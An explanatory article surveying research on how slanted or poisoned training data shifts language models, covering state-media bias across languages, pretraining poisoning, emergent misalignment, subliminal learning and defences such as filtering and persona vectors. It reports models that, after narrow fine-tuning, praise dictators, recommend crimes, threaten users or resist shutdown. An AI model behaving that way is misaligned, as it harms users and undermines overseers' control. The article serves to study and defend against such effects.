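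The slant was strongest for questions in simplified Chinese, the script of the added text, followed by traditional Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. Questions in English were also affected, but less. Answers about other countries changed much less than answers about China.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If state media has influenced commercial models in the same way, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 in a preregistered experiment. They asked it questions in both languages about leaders, institutions and political systems, then translated the answers so that raters saw each pair in a single language.

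Nine research assistants, all fluent in Chinese, compared answers originally written in Chinese and English and chose the more favourable one, without knowing which was which. For 70 questions about China, they chose the Chinese answer 75.3% of the time on average. For 191 questions about other countries, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, although they clearly favoured the Chinese answer on some of these questions and the English one on others.

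With an LLM judge and a somewhat different set of questions, the researchers extended the test to more models.

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

The larger model in each company's pair showed the bigger difference. Claude Opus judged the Claude models and GPT-4o judged the GPT models, so comparisons between the companies are less reliable. Several models' answers about Russia and North Korea were also more favourable in Chinese, while those about the United States and Britain showed no clear pattern.

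The difference also appeared with questions from real people. Waight and colleagues used 822 requests mentioning Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Again, all the commercial models were more favourable in Chinese. In a separate sample of political requests from WildChat, 30% were for information or opinions, and half were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay. A slant could therefore also reach people who read the writing but never used the chatbot.

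The language of the question causes the difference, because the researchers changed nothing else. They cannot be sure why the language matters. Chinese writing about China might be more favourable than English writing even without state control, and companies may train their models to handle political questions differently in each language. Censorship is another possible cause, because removing criticism from the web makes the remaining text more favourable even if nothing is added.

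State influence can also be more direct, since China regulates the companies that build models there. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China on 99% of the questions. Whatever shaped DeepSeek's answers evidently had a much stronger effect than any state influence through the web text in GPT-4o's training data.

### Does the pattern hold in other countries?

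Text in Spanish or Arabic comes from many countries, so it would be hard to trace a slant in those languages to one government. Waight and colleagues therefore chose 37 countries, not including China, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. They asked four commercial models about each country in its own language and in English, and compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index, a yearly ranking by Reporters Without Borders.

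For countries with less press freedom, the models tended to be more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. For countries with the freest press, the two languages gave similar results, or the national language was slightly less favourable. The trend did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so it is unlikely that some languages produce more favourable answers about every country. Using Spanish instead of English for comparison gave similar results, as did using Chinese, except with Claude Sonnet.

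This is still a correlation across countries. The study used 4,941 questions, but press freedom varies only between the 37 countries, so there are far fewer than 4,941 independent observations. Countries with little press freedom may also differ in other ways, such as how much text in their language is online or how well companies have tested their models in that language. The result is consistent with state media influencing models, but the evidence that it can comes from the added-pretraining experiment.

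### Left-leaning and right-leaning text

Training data can also be politically uneven without government involvement. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open models and used two language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
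|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3, instruction tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Most documents were neutral, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The imbalance was largest in the two later stages, which contained less political text overall. On a test set of news articles, the classifiers recognised 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

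Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. They scored each dataset's stance on an issue as

$$\frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

where $S$ is the number of documents that support a policy and $O$ the number that oppose it. If 60 documents support a policy and 40 oppose it, the score is 0.2. To measure each model's stance, they asked it to respond to 239 political statements, with 72 versions of each statement and 30 answers per version.

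The stances of models and data were strongly correlated, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. For OLMo 3, the correlation was about 0.91 before instruction tuning and rose only to 0.96 afterwards. This could mean that models acquire their political stances mainly in pretraining.

However, the pretraining datasets also resembled one another, with an average correlation of 0.96. OLMo 3's answers would therefore probably match Falcon 2's data almost as well as its own, so the 0.88 cannot show that either model's particular dataset was responsible. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as associative, not causal.

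A correlation also does not measure whether a model exaggerates the slant in its data. If a dataset scored 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4 on three issues and a model scored 0.4, −0.2 and 0.8, the correlation would be perfect, although the model's stances were twice as strong.

In an earlier experiment, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on partisan news and social media posts. On the Political Compass Test, the models generally shifted towards the politics of their new text. The bias also carried over into later tasks, such as detecting hate speech and misinformation. These results make it more plausible that one-sided text causes the bias, but the test is sensitive to wording, so the size of the shifts is hard to interpret. The partisan text also came at the end of pretraining, as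 in the experiment with Chinese news.

### Does the slant survive later training?

Instruction tuning and preference training could weaken a slant from pretraining, hide it or leave it intact.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted pretraining text that promoted one option over another in comparisons of products and of facts. They called this *belief manipulation*. It needs no trigger phrase, so it could affect anyone who asks for the comparison. After training the models to be chatbots, the researchers tested them on questions not in the planted text. The models still consistently favoured the promoted option in both kinds of comparison.

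*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* uses a similar design with pairs of rival companies and shows how much of the preference was lost. The instruction-tuning data contained no planted text. This table gives the results when 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were slanted.

| Weights | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
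| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

In the largest model, the final shift was between 2.3 and 3.3 points whether slanted text had made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, so a hundredfold difference in its share no longer mattered much. Shifts this small could partly be noise, since they were measured on only three pairs of companies.

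These results conflict with the pseudo-example illustration, in which unrelated text has no effect on a slant. One possible explanation is that instruction tuning changes how a model responds to questions in general, so that it relies less on the wording of its pretraining text. In line with this, planted text laid out as a conversation with an assistant, or as a labelled question and answer, still shifted the largest model by 2 to 3 points after instruction tuning. The same kind of text without labels left no shift, although its effect had been almost as large before tuning. Ordinary articles and comments look more like the unlabelled text.

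The language of the later training can matter too. When Waight and colleagues translated their instruction-tuning data into Chinese, the added Chinese text had a smaller effect. A developer who fine-tunes mostly in English may therefore leave more of a slant in place for people who write in other languages.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of text about AI that behaves well or badly. More synthetic documents about *misaligned* AI, meaning AI that acts against people's intentions, made the models themselves notably more misaligned. More documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%.

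Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The one-sided text changed how the models acted, as well as how they might describe the subject. A model asked to behave as an AI assistant belongs to the category that the documents describe. A model writing about a mayor is not itself a mayor, so the result doesn't show that hostile text about a politician would change a model's conduct.

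Pretraining slants can survive later training, but how much survives varies widely. The commercial models that Waight and colleagues audited had completed their developers' full training and still answered differently in Chinese and English. If state media caused part of that difference, its influence survived the later training, but the audits cannot show how large that part was.

### Text from training and text from web search

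Many chatbots search the web while answering a question and add the pages they find to the model's input, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. A slanted page can then influence the answer without changing the model's weights.

Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, articles from state media and asked which country each territory belonged to. The articles moved the answers towards the publishing country's claims. English-language articles, which governments write largely for foreign readers, had the strongest effect.

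The researchers also measured how often the English answers agreed with Wikipedia. Retrieving Wikipedia articles increased agreement in seven of eight settings. Retrieving state media reduced it in eight of sixteen settings and increased it in two. When they supplied articles from all the countries claiming a territory, the answers became more consistent across languages but agreed with Wikipedia least often. Competing sources can evidently reduce one country's advantage without making the answers more accurate.

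The difference between training and retrieval matters in the dispute over the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Some researchers suspect that the network exists mainly to influence AI systems, because the sites have few human readers. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots it audited repeated false claims spread by the network in about a third of their answers. Some answers linked to the network's pages.

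Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much less of this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small study of four chatbots. About 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's sites. They argue that these references appear mostly where reliable sources have published little on a subject, so a chatbot's search finds few alternatives.

The two results are not directly comparable. NewsGuard asked only about false claims that the network had already spread, and some of its questions assumed the claim was true or asked for text promoting it. That is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but it gives a higher rate than ordinary use would.

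Neither result shows that the network has influenced a model through its training data. A link to one of its pages suggests that the chatbot found the page while answering. A false claim without a link could come from training, from a search or from the question itself. Researchers could tell these sources apart by asking the same neutral questions with web search turned off, or by checking for memorised phrases as Waight and colleagues did. The remedy also depends on the source, because a company can immediately block a website from its chatbot's searches, but that does not remove what the model has already learned.

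## Do biased examples change attitudes on subjects they never mention?

Slanted examples about Joe Biden barely changed what Alpaca wrote about Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, but other narrow datasets have had much wider effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. The same year, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a model trained on lists of numbers develops a preference for owls.

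### From bad code to bad conduct

Betley and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with an answer that contained a vulnerability the user had not asked for and gave no warning of it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance. The 6% is probably the better guide, since researchers may select the questions that show an effect most clearly.

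An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish.

In a control experiment, the researchers kept the vulnerable code but had the user ask for it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The code was nearly identical, so the misalignment apparently came from what the original examples implied about the assistant, which gave unsafe programs to people who trusted it.

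Later work makes that contrast less clear. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1 trained on the classroom version also gave misaligned answers when the test question mentioned an educational purpose. Nadaf repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-14B and found that 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on the original data and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the classroom version, so the contrast was absent or reversed.

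Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that wrong answers in other fields can cause broad misalignment, as bad code does. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and then write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, but training it on the correct answers did not. The subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

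The test for emergent misalignment counted answers that showed malice or promoted illegal or unethical acts. It would miss a model that had only become less favourable towards every politician, so emergent misalignment is evidence of a change in conduct more than in sentiment.

### How much of the data has to be bad?

Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice (1,500 examples) and at 75% for code (4,500 examples). These shares are 500 and 1,500 times the 0.05% that shifted Alpaca's sentiment about Biden. The researchers caution that 25% is not a lower limit. They also detected an internal sign of misalignment at 5%, when the models' answers still looked normal.

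Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. They tested the models on the usual questions, then again with instructions to write the answer as a Python string, which made the test resemble the training data.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, usual test | GPT-4o, code-like test | GPT-4.1, usual test | GPT-4.1, code-like test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
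| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The table shows the percentage of answers that were misaligned. Even with 90% insecure code, the models looked almost normal on the usual test. With the code-like instructions, some misalignment appeared with only 5% insecure code.

Wang and colleagues saw misalignment on ordinary questions when 75% of the training data was insecure code, while Dubiński and colleagues saw almost none at 90%. The type of good data may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code, so the requests didn't indicate which kind of answer would follow. When insecure code is mixed with chat, the type of request makes the two easy to separate. The two teams also used different judges and training settings.

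A second experiment trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to the usual general questions. But it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip. A developer who tested this model only with general questions would conclude that the poisonous recipes had done no harm.

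### The persona account

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to characters, or *personas*, that a model learns in pretraining. Web text includes the words of careful experts, con artists and villains, and a model has to imitate all of them to predict the text well. If the fine-tuning data consist of bad advice, a shift towards a character who gives bad advice makes every training answer more probable. That character also talks about power, money and crime in a typical way, so the model's answers on those subjects change too.

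A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the model gives a 99% probability to a careful assistant and 1% to a malicious one. The careful assistant writes vulnerable code 5% of the time and the malicious one 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each vulnerable example multiplies the odds of the malicious assistant by 0.50/0.05, or 10. The odds start at 1 to 99, so after three examples they are about 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. If a user asks for vulnerable code for a class, both assistants supply it, so the odds don't change.

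Each secure example multiplies the odds of a malicious assistant by 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. So it takes between three and four secure examples to cancel one vulnerable example, and the odds rise overall only if more than about 22% of the examples are vulnerable. That threshold depends on invented numbers, and training does not literally apply Bayes' rule. But the calculation suggests why the share of bad examples matters and why good examples can keep a persona from becoming more likely.

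It also suggests why Alpaca's hostility towards Biden stayed narrow. At least 98% of its training data was ordinary, and a mildly critical answer about a president is weak evidence of a malicious author, because careful writers criticise presidents too. The balanced half of Min and colleagues' data probably helped their models link the hostility to one name, much as GPT-4o linked poison to fish.

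### Evidence for personas

Wang and colleagues looked for personas with a *sparse autoencoder*, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into features, each ideally standing for one concept. Of about 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active after training on bad data. They then tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one.

The most effective feature was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also distinguished all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. A few hundred good examples were enough to suppress the misalignment, so the earlier training had probably changed which persona the model used rather than built a new one.

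Reinforcement learning also produced emergent misalignment in models when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A score carries much less information than a written answer, so the malicious persona was probably in the models before this training. The written reasoning of some of these models included the phrase "bad boy persona".

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text linked to the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

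Personas that are not malicious also spread to new subjects. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that learned a character from advice in one field and kept it in others, such as health and car maintenance. Flattery and confident fabrication carried over more strongly than evil did.

How far a persona spreads seems to depend on how strongly the model has learned it. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often models showed a persona inside and outside the subject of their training. Plotted on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the two rates formed a nearly straight line. A line fitted to some models also predicted the rates of a model left out. These predictions were very accurate for flattery (a median R² of 0.94, where 1 is perfect) and less accurate for unsafe behaviour (0.67). Restricting training with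 LoRA did not substantially change the pattern for unsafe behaviour.

The persona account also fits data with nothing harmful in them. Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025) that small sets of harmless-looking facts changed the persona a model adopted. Such facts may point to one kind of person only when read together. Dubiński and colleagues included a "Hitler persona" dataset in their tests. Their training prompts included an added instruction that presented the behaviour as acceptable. This kept misalignment out of answers to ordinary questions, but prompts resembling the instruction, including some innocent ones, brought it back.

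### Rivals to the persona account

An alternative view, which Nadaf calls the accumulation account, explains the spread as a side effect of training, with no need for a persona. On this view, fine-tuning changes whichever internal directions help with the narrow task, and some of those directions also happen to affect other behaviour.

To test the two accounts, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B process the same responses twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. Only the description changed, so it caused any difference in the model's internal activity. Much of this difference was the same across four unrelated fields, including code.

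When Nadaf blocked the shared part of that difference throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random part of the same size had no effect. Adding the shared part to the untrained model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four fields also caused more broad misalignment than the accumulation account predicts.

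These results favour the persona account, but blocking the shared part also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the lack of misalignment could mean only that the training had failed. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the same code with the classroom explanation did. But a step on harmless chat pushed it even further, so this result is ambiguous. All the evidence comes from one model and one author.

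*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers another explanation, that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and stable. A proposed test would add a second training goal that preserves the model's other characters during harmful fine-tuning. If the assistant still turned malicious, this damage would not be necessary for emergent misalignment.

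The mixed-data experiments complicate the persona account but don't refute it. A model that is malicious about fishing and helpful about everything else isn't applying one persona everywhere. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models can learn conditional personas, which appear only in certain contexts.

### Preferences passed on through numbers

In emergent misalignment, a person who reads the training examples can see that the code or advice is bad. In subliminal learning, the bias is much harder to see. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Cloud and colleagues gave a *teacher* model a hidden instruction saying it loved owls. They had it continue sequences of numbers and removed any output that referred to the trait. Then they fine-tuned a *student*, another copy of the same model, on the remaining numbers.

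*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. A misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with negative associations.

The usual explanation relies on the teacher and student starting as the same model. The instruction to love owls slightly shifts the teacher's internal activity, which changes the probabilities it assigns to each possible next number. Because the student starts as the same model, the easiest way for it to match those probabilities may be to make the same shift, which would also give it a liking for owls.

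Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, work this out for a simplified case, in which both shifts consist of a single list of numbers (a vector) added to the model's internal activity. If the teacher's shift is a small vector $\Delta$, the student's first training step, averaged over enough data, points in the direction

$$F\Delta$$

Here $F$ is a matrix that measures how strongly each internal direction affects the number sequences. To find out whether this step brings the student closer to the teacher, we can take its product with the teacher's shift:

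$$\Delta\cdot F\Delta=\sum_i \lambda_i\,\delta_i^2$$

For each direction $i$, $\delta_i$ is the size of the teacher's shift and $\lambda_i$ is that direction's effect on the numbers. Neither $\lambda_i$ nor $\delta_i^2$ can be negative, so the sum can't be negative. A small first step therefore moves the student towards the teacher, or at worst sideways. With a different student, the same numbers may correspond to different internal directions, so this guarantee no longer holds.

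### The steering-vector account

A *steering vector* is a vector that changes a model's behaviour in a particular way when researchers add it to the model's internal activity. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that subliminal learning mostly passes on one such vector. They calculated the teacher's vector as

$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\text{average}\big[h(\text{trait instruction},x)-h(\text{neutral instruction},x)\big]$$

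where $h$ is the model's internal activity and $x$ is a request for numbers. They calculated the student's vector by comparing its activity before and after fine-tuning.

The two vectors became closely aligned during training, but a student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher showed little alignment. When the researchers removed the vector from a teacher that still had its instruction, the teacher's numbers passed on almost none of the preference. When they added the vector to a model without the instruction, that model's numbers passed on the preference. In the trained student, undoing the change along its own vector removed more than half of the effect.

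The account also helps explain why only some preferences pass from teacher to student. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals and found that the student tended to learn a preference if the teacher's vector could produce it directly. For Qwen, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs could not produce the preference, and the student did not learn it. Peacocks were an exception. Their vector worked, but the student learned the preference only after ten passes over the data instead of two.

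Earlier explanations focused on which tokens carry the signal. One proposed that certain number tokens are linked to certain animal tokens, so raising the probability of one raises the other. Schrodi and colleagues showed that subliminal learning persists without such linked tokens. They traced it to *divergence tokens*, where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. These made up about 10% of the data in the experiments in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026). The steering-vector account is compatible with the role of divergence tokens, since they could carry the information about the vector.

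Blank and colleagues found that adding the student's vector to the original Qwen model did not fully reproduce the student's liking for cats. They mainly studied students trained with LoRA, and the effect on preferences disappeared when they trained all the weights.

### Is it a side effect of LoRA?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) extend that last result in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA's *rank* limits how many independent changes training can make to each block of weights. The researchers trained Qwen on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, then measured how often the trained model named a wolf. The original model did so 8.9% of the time.

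| LoRA rank | Answers naming a wolf |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

The preference also depended on the system prompt, the hidden text that precedes a conversation. At rank 32, the rate fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when the researchers removed the system prompt that the student had seen in training. They conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably.

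Whether the effect requires LoRA is still disputed. Feng claims in the title of a LessWrong post, cited by Chen and colleagues, that the effect occurs at every rank with the right learning rate and enough data. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains models, so the strong results that Cloud and colleagues obtained with GPT models do not establish whether LoRA is necessary.

The teacher and student may not have to share a starting model either. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still found effects specific to the teacher's trait when the two came from different model families, though they were noisier. Gisler and colleagues cite another experiment that found transfer between models through ordinary-language answers, but those answers still contained some associations with the trait.

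### Paraphrases that contradict the preference

Gisler and colleagues used ordinary sentences because number sequences are unusual training data. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a particular animal and had it write multiple paraphrases of 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. They discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning or contained keywords related to the animal, then trained another copy of the model on 10,000 of the rest. They compared this copy with one trained on paraphrases written without the instruction about the animal.

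| Animal | Rise in preference |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (not significant) |
| Elephant | 2.6 points |
| Wolf | 2.1 points |

In a second experiment, the sentences insulted the animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The teacher had to keep the insult when paraphrasing, but the student's preference still rose by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. Paraphrases of the same insults from a neutral teacher had no significant effect.

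Softer wording is unlikely to explain these results. A second LLM judge and a manual check found that the teacher had weakened or reversed the insult in 0.3% of the accepted dolphin paraphrases and 0.1% of the eagle ones. No one checked the full set by hand, so small differences in meaning could remain.

The neutral teacher's insults did not make the student like dolphins less, but paraphrasing an insult doesn't require the model to give an opinion. Alpaca, by contrast, learned to answer questions about Biden rather than reword someone else's view of him. So the result does not mean that a model ignores what its training text says.

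### How much teacher output does it take?

Subliminal-learning datasets usually consist entirely of teacher output, so these experiments do not show that a few planted examples are enough. Gisler and colleagues used 10,000 examples and repeated them ten times. Weckbecker and colleagues obtained the full effect for one animal from the most influential 30% of the examples, but deleted the rest instead of replacing it with ordinary text.

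Dong and colleagues measured how the effect grows with the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, the student's preference shifted most toward the teacher's favorite animal in only 2 of 16 cases. A teacher that loved tigers, for instance, might shift its student most toward lions. With 40,000 examples, the student shifted most toward the teacher's favorite in 14 of 16 cases.

They also tested an "evil" teacher model whose output did not mention the trait. LLM judges and people assessed the student model's answers to 300 prompts.

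| Examples from the teacher | Unsafe answers, LLM judges | Unsafe answers, people |
|---|---|---|
| None (neutral teacher instead) | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| 20,000 | 23.0% | 25.3% |
| 40,000 | 33.7% | 38.0% |

Repeating a small set of examples is not an adequate substitute for adding different ones. When Dong and colleagues kept the total at 60,000 training rows, the model showed the trait more strongly as the number of different examples increased.

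Chen and colleagues attribute this need for data mainly to noise. A teacher that gives the number 7 a probability of 30% and 4 a probability of 28% writes only one number at a time, so a student needs many samples to detect the difference. In their simplified model, the variance of the noise in direction $i$ approaches $1/(N\lambda_i)$ with long training, where $N$ is the number of training tokens. A preference in a direction with a hundredth of the effect on the numbers therefore takes 100 times as many tokens to learn equally precisely.

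The student recovered the teacher's vector almost exactly from a few hundred sequences when it was trained on the teacher's full probabilities. With only the sampled numbers, it fell well short even after tens of thousands of sequences. Training changed only the added vector, so the same explanation may not hold when training changes the model's weights.

The hidden signal probably contributed little to Alpaca's shift on Biden, because the slanted examples were few and came from a different model. Retraining a model on tens of thousands of its own answers comes much closer to the conditions in which subliminal learning occurs.

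## Can a learned bias be found and removed?

A developer can look for biased examples before training, trace a bias in the trained model back to the examples that caused it, or try to remove the bias with further training. Researchers have tested all three defences, though often on behaviours other than sentiment.

### Filtering out poor answers

Yan and colleagues tested a filter that selects training examples by quality, without checking for bias. ChatGPT rated every example, and the researchers kept only those that scored above a threshold. They borrowed the method from AlpaGasus, a project that aimed to train a better Alpaca on fewer examples.

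The filter nearly cancelled the effect of the slanted examples in three of the six runs: negative on Biden, negative on OpenAI and positive on OpenAI. In the other three, it weakened the slant but did not remove it. The table's first column of figures shows how far GPT-4's rating of answer quality (out of 10) fell when text-davinci-003, which wrote the examples, had to slant its answers to the test requests. The other figures are calculated from Yan and colleagues' counts.

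| Examples | Quality lost to the slant | Left after filtering | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative on OpenAI | 2.4 | about 3 of 520 | 99% |
| Negative on Biden | 2.1 | about 14 of 520 | 97% |
| Positive on OpenAI | 1.1 | about 12 of 520 | 98% |
| Negative on abortion | 0.8 | about 64 of 520 | 88% |
| Positive on abortion | 0.6 | about 83 of 520 | 84% |
| Positive on Biden | 0.6 | about 106 of 520 | 80% |
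| Ordinary examples | – | about 9,150 of 51,482 | 82% |

The filter worked when the slanted answers fitted their questions badly. A slanted answer follows an instruction, such as to be subtly negative, that the training example leaves out, so it looks like a poor response to a plain request to analyse a health-care plan. When the slant barely lowered the answers' quality, the filter mostly missed it. It removed the positive Biden examples slightly less often than ordinary ones, so their share of the data rose from 1% to 1.14%. Any benefit in that run came from having fewer slanted examples overall, not from recognising them.

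Well-written partisan text would therefore pass. For example, a good columnist's attack on a mayor's housing plan is an excellent answer to a request for an opinion piece. The one-sided news articles that Bowen and colleagues imagined would also pass, because no single article has anything wrong with it. Most pretraining text doesn't answer a request, so there is no mismatch to find.

The filter also raised many false alarms. In the negative Biden run, it removed about 42,800 examples to catch 506 slanted ones, so only about one in 85 removed examples was slanted. The false alarms may not matter for Alpaca, whose data contained many weak answers, but they would matter if people had to inspect every flagged example. A much better detector would have the same problem. If a detector caught 95% of slanted examples and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, then in a dataset of 52,000 examples with 52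 slanted ones, it would flag about 49 slanted examples and 519 others.

### Removing sources and adding balance

Developers can also judge text by its source. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) did this in *TildeOpen LLM* for a model with 30 billion weights that covers 34 European languages. They excluded websites linked to propaganda and disinformation, using blacklists such as the one kept by Latvia's media regulator.

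The TildeOpen team still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian text in the remaining Russian data. That fits Waight and colleagues' finding that most copies of Chinese state text were on sites not known to belong to the government or the press. So the team used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 clusters by vocabulary, and removed the clusters with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

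Removing whole topics from the training data also removes opposing views, such as those of Russian critics of the war, who write about geopolitics too. The five benchmarks that Bergmanis and colleagues used to compare the base model with others cover grammar, reading and knowledge, so they don't measure whether the removal made its answers less slanted. If the pseudo-example illustration is right, a model trained on little text about a subject is also easier to slant later.

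Adding balanced text avoids that loss. It cut Alpaca's negative-response rate for Biden from 44.5% to 13%, but Yan and colleagues point out that a developer can't cover every controversial subject in advance and that extra data make training more expensive. Tice and colleagues found that the same approach worked in pretraining. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered misalignment scores much more than removing text about badly behaved AI, which lowered them only from 45% to 31%.

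### Predicting a shift before training

People are not good at predicting what a dataset will do to a model. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to build thousands of datasets that look ordinary but cause unrelated behaviours, such as threatening the user. They showed some of these to machine-learning researchers, who had to choose which of eight behaviours each dataset would cause. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right in 63% of 168 trials. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because most of the datasets caused several of the behaviours.

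A GPT-5.6 model was right in 86% of trials, but it often answered "resisting shutdown", a behaviour that 67% of the datasets caused. Each dataset was built to produce one behaviour, and the model named that one 57% of the time, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% by chance. None of the eight behaviours was hostility to a real person. Openly slanted answers about a politician should be easier to spot, at least for someone who reads enough of them.

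*Persona vectors*, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, use the model's internal activity instead. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a developer needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language to extract its vector automatically. The calculation resembles the one for a teacher's steering vector: average internal activity on answers with the trait, minus the average on answers without it. To screen a dataset $D$, the developer can run its examples through the model and measure how far their internal activity, $h$, points along the vector, $v$:

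$$s(D)=\text{average over } D \text{ of } \frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

If a dataset scores higher than ordinary data, training on it is predicted to strengthen the trait, and if it scores lower, to weaken it. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) report in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* that Chen, Arditi and colleagues found strong correlations between these scores and the changes that followed training, for traits including flattery and a tendency to make things up.

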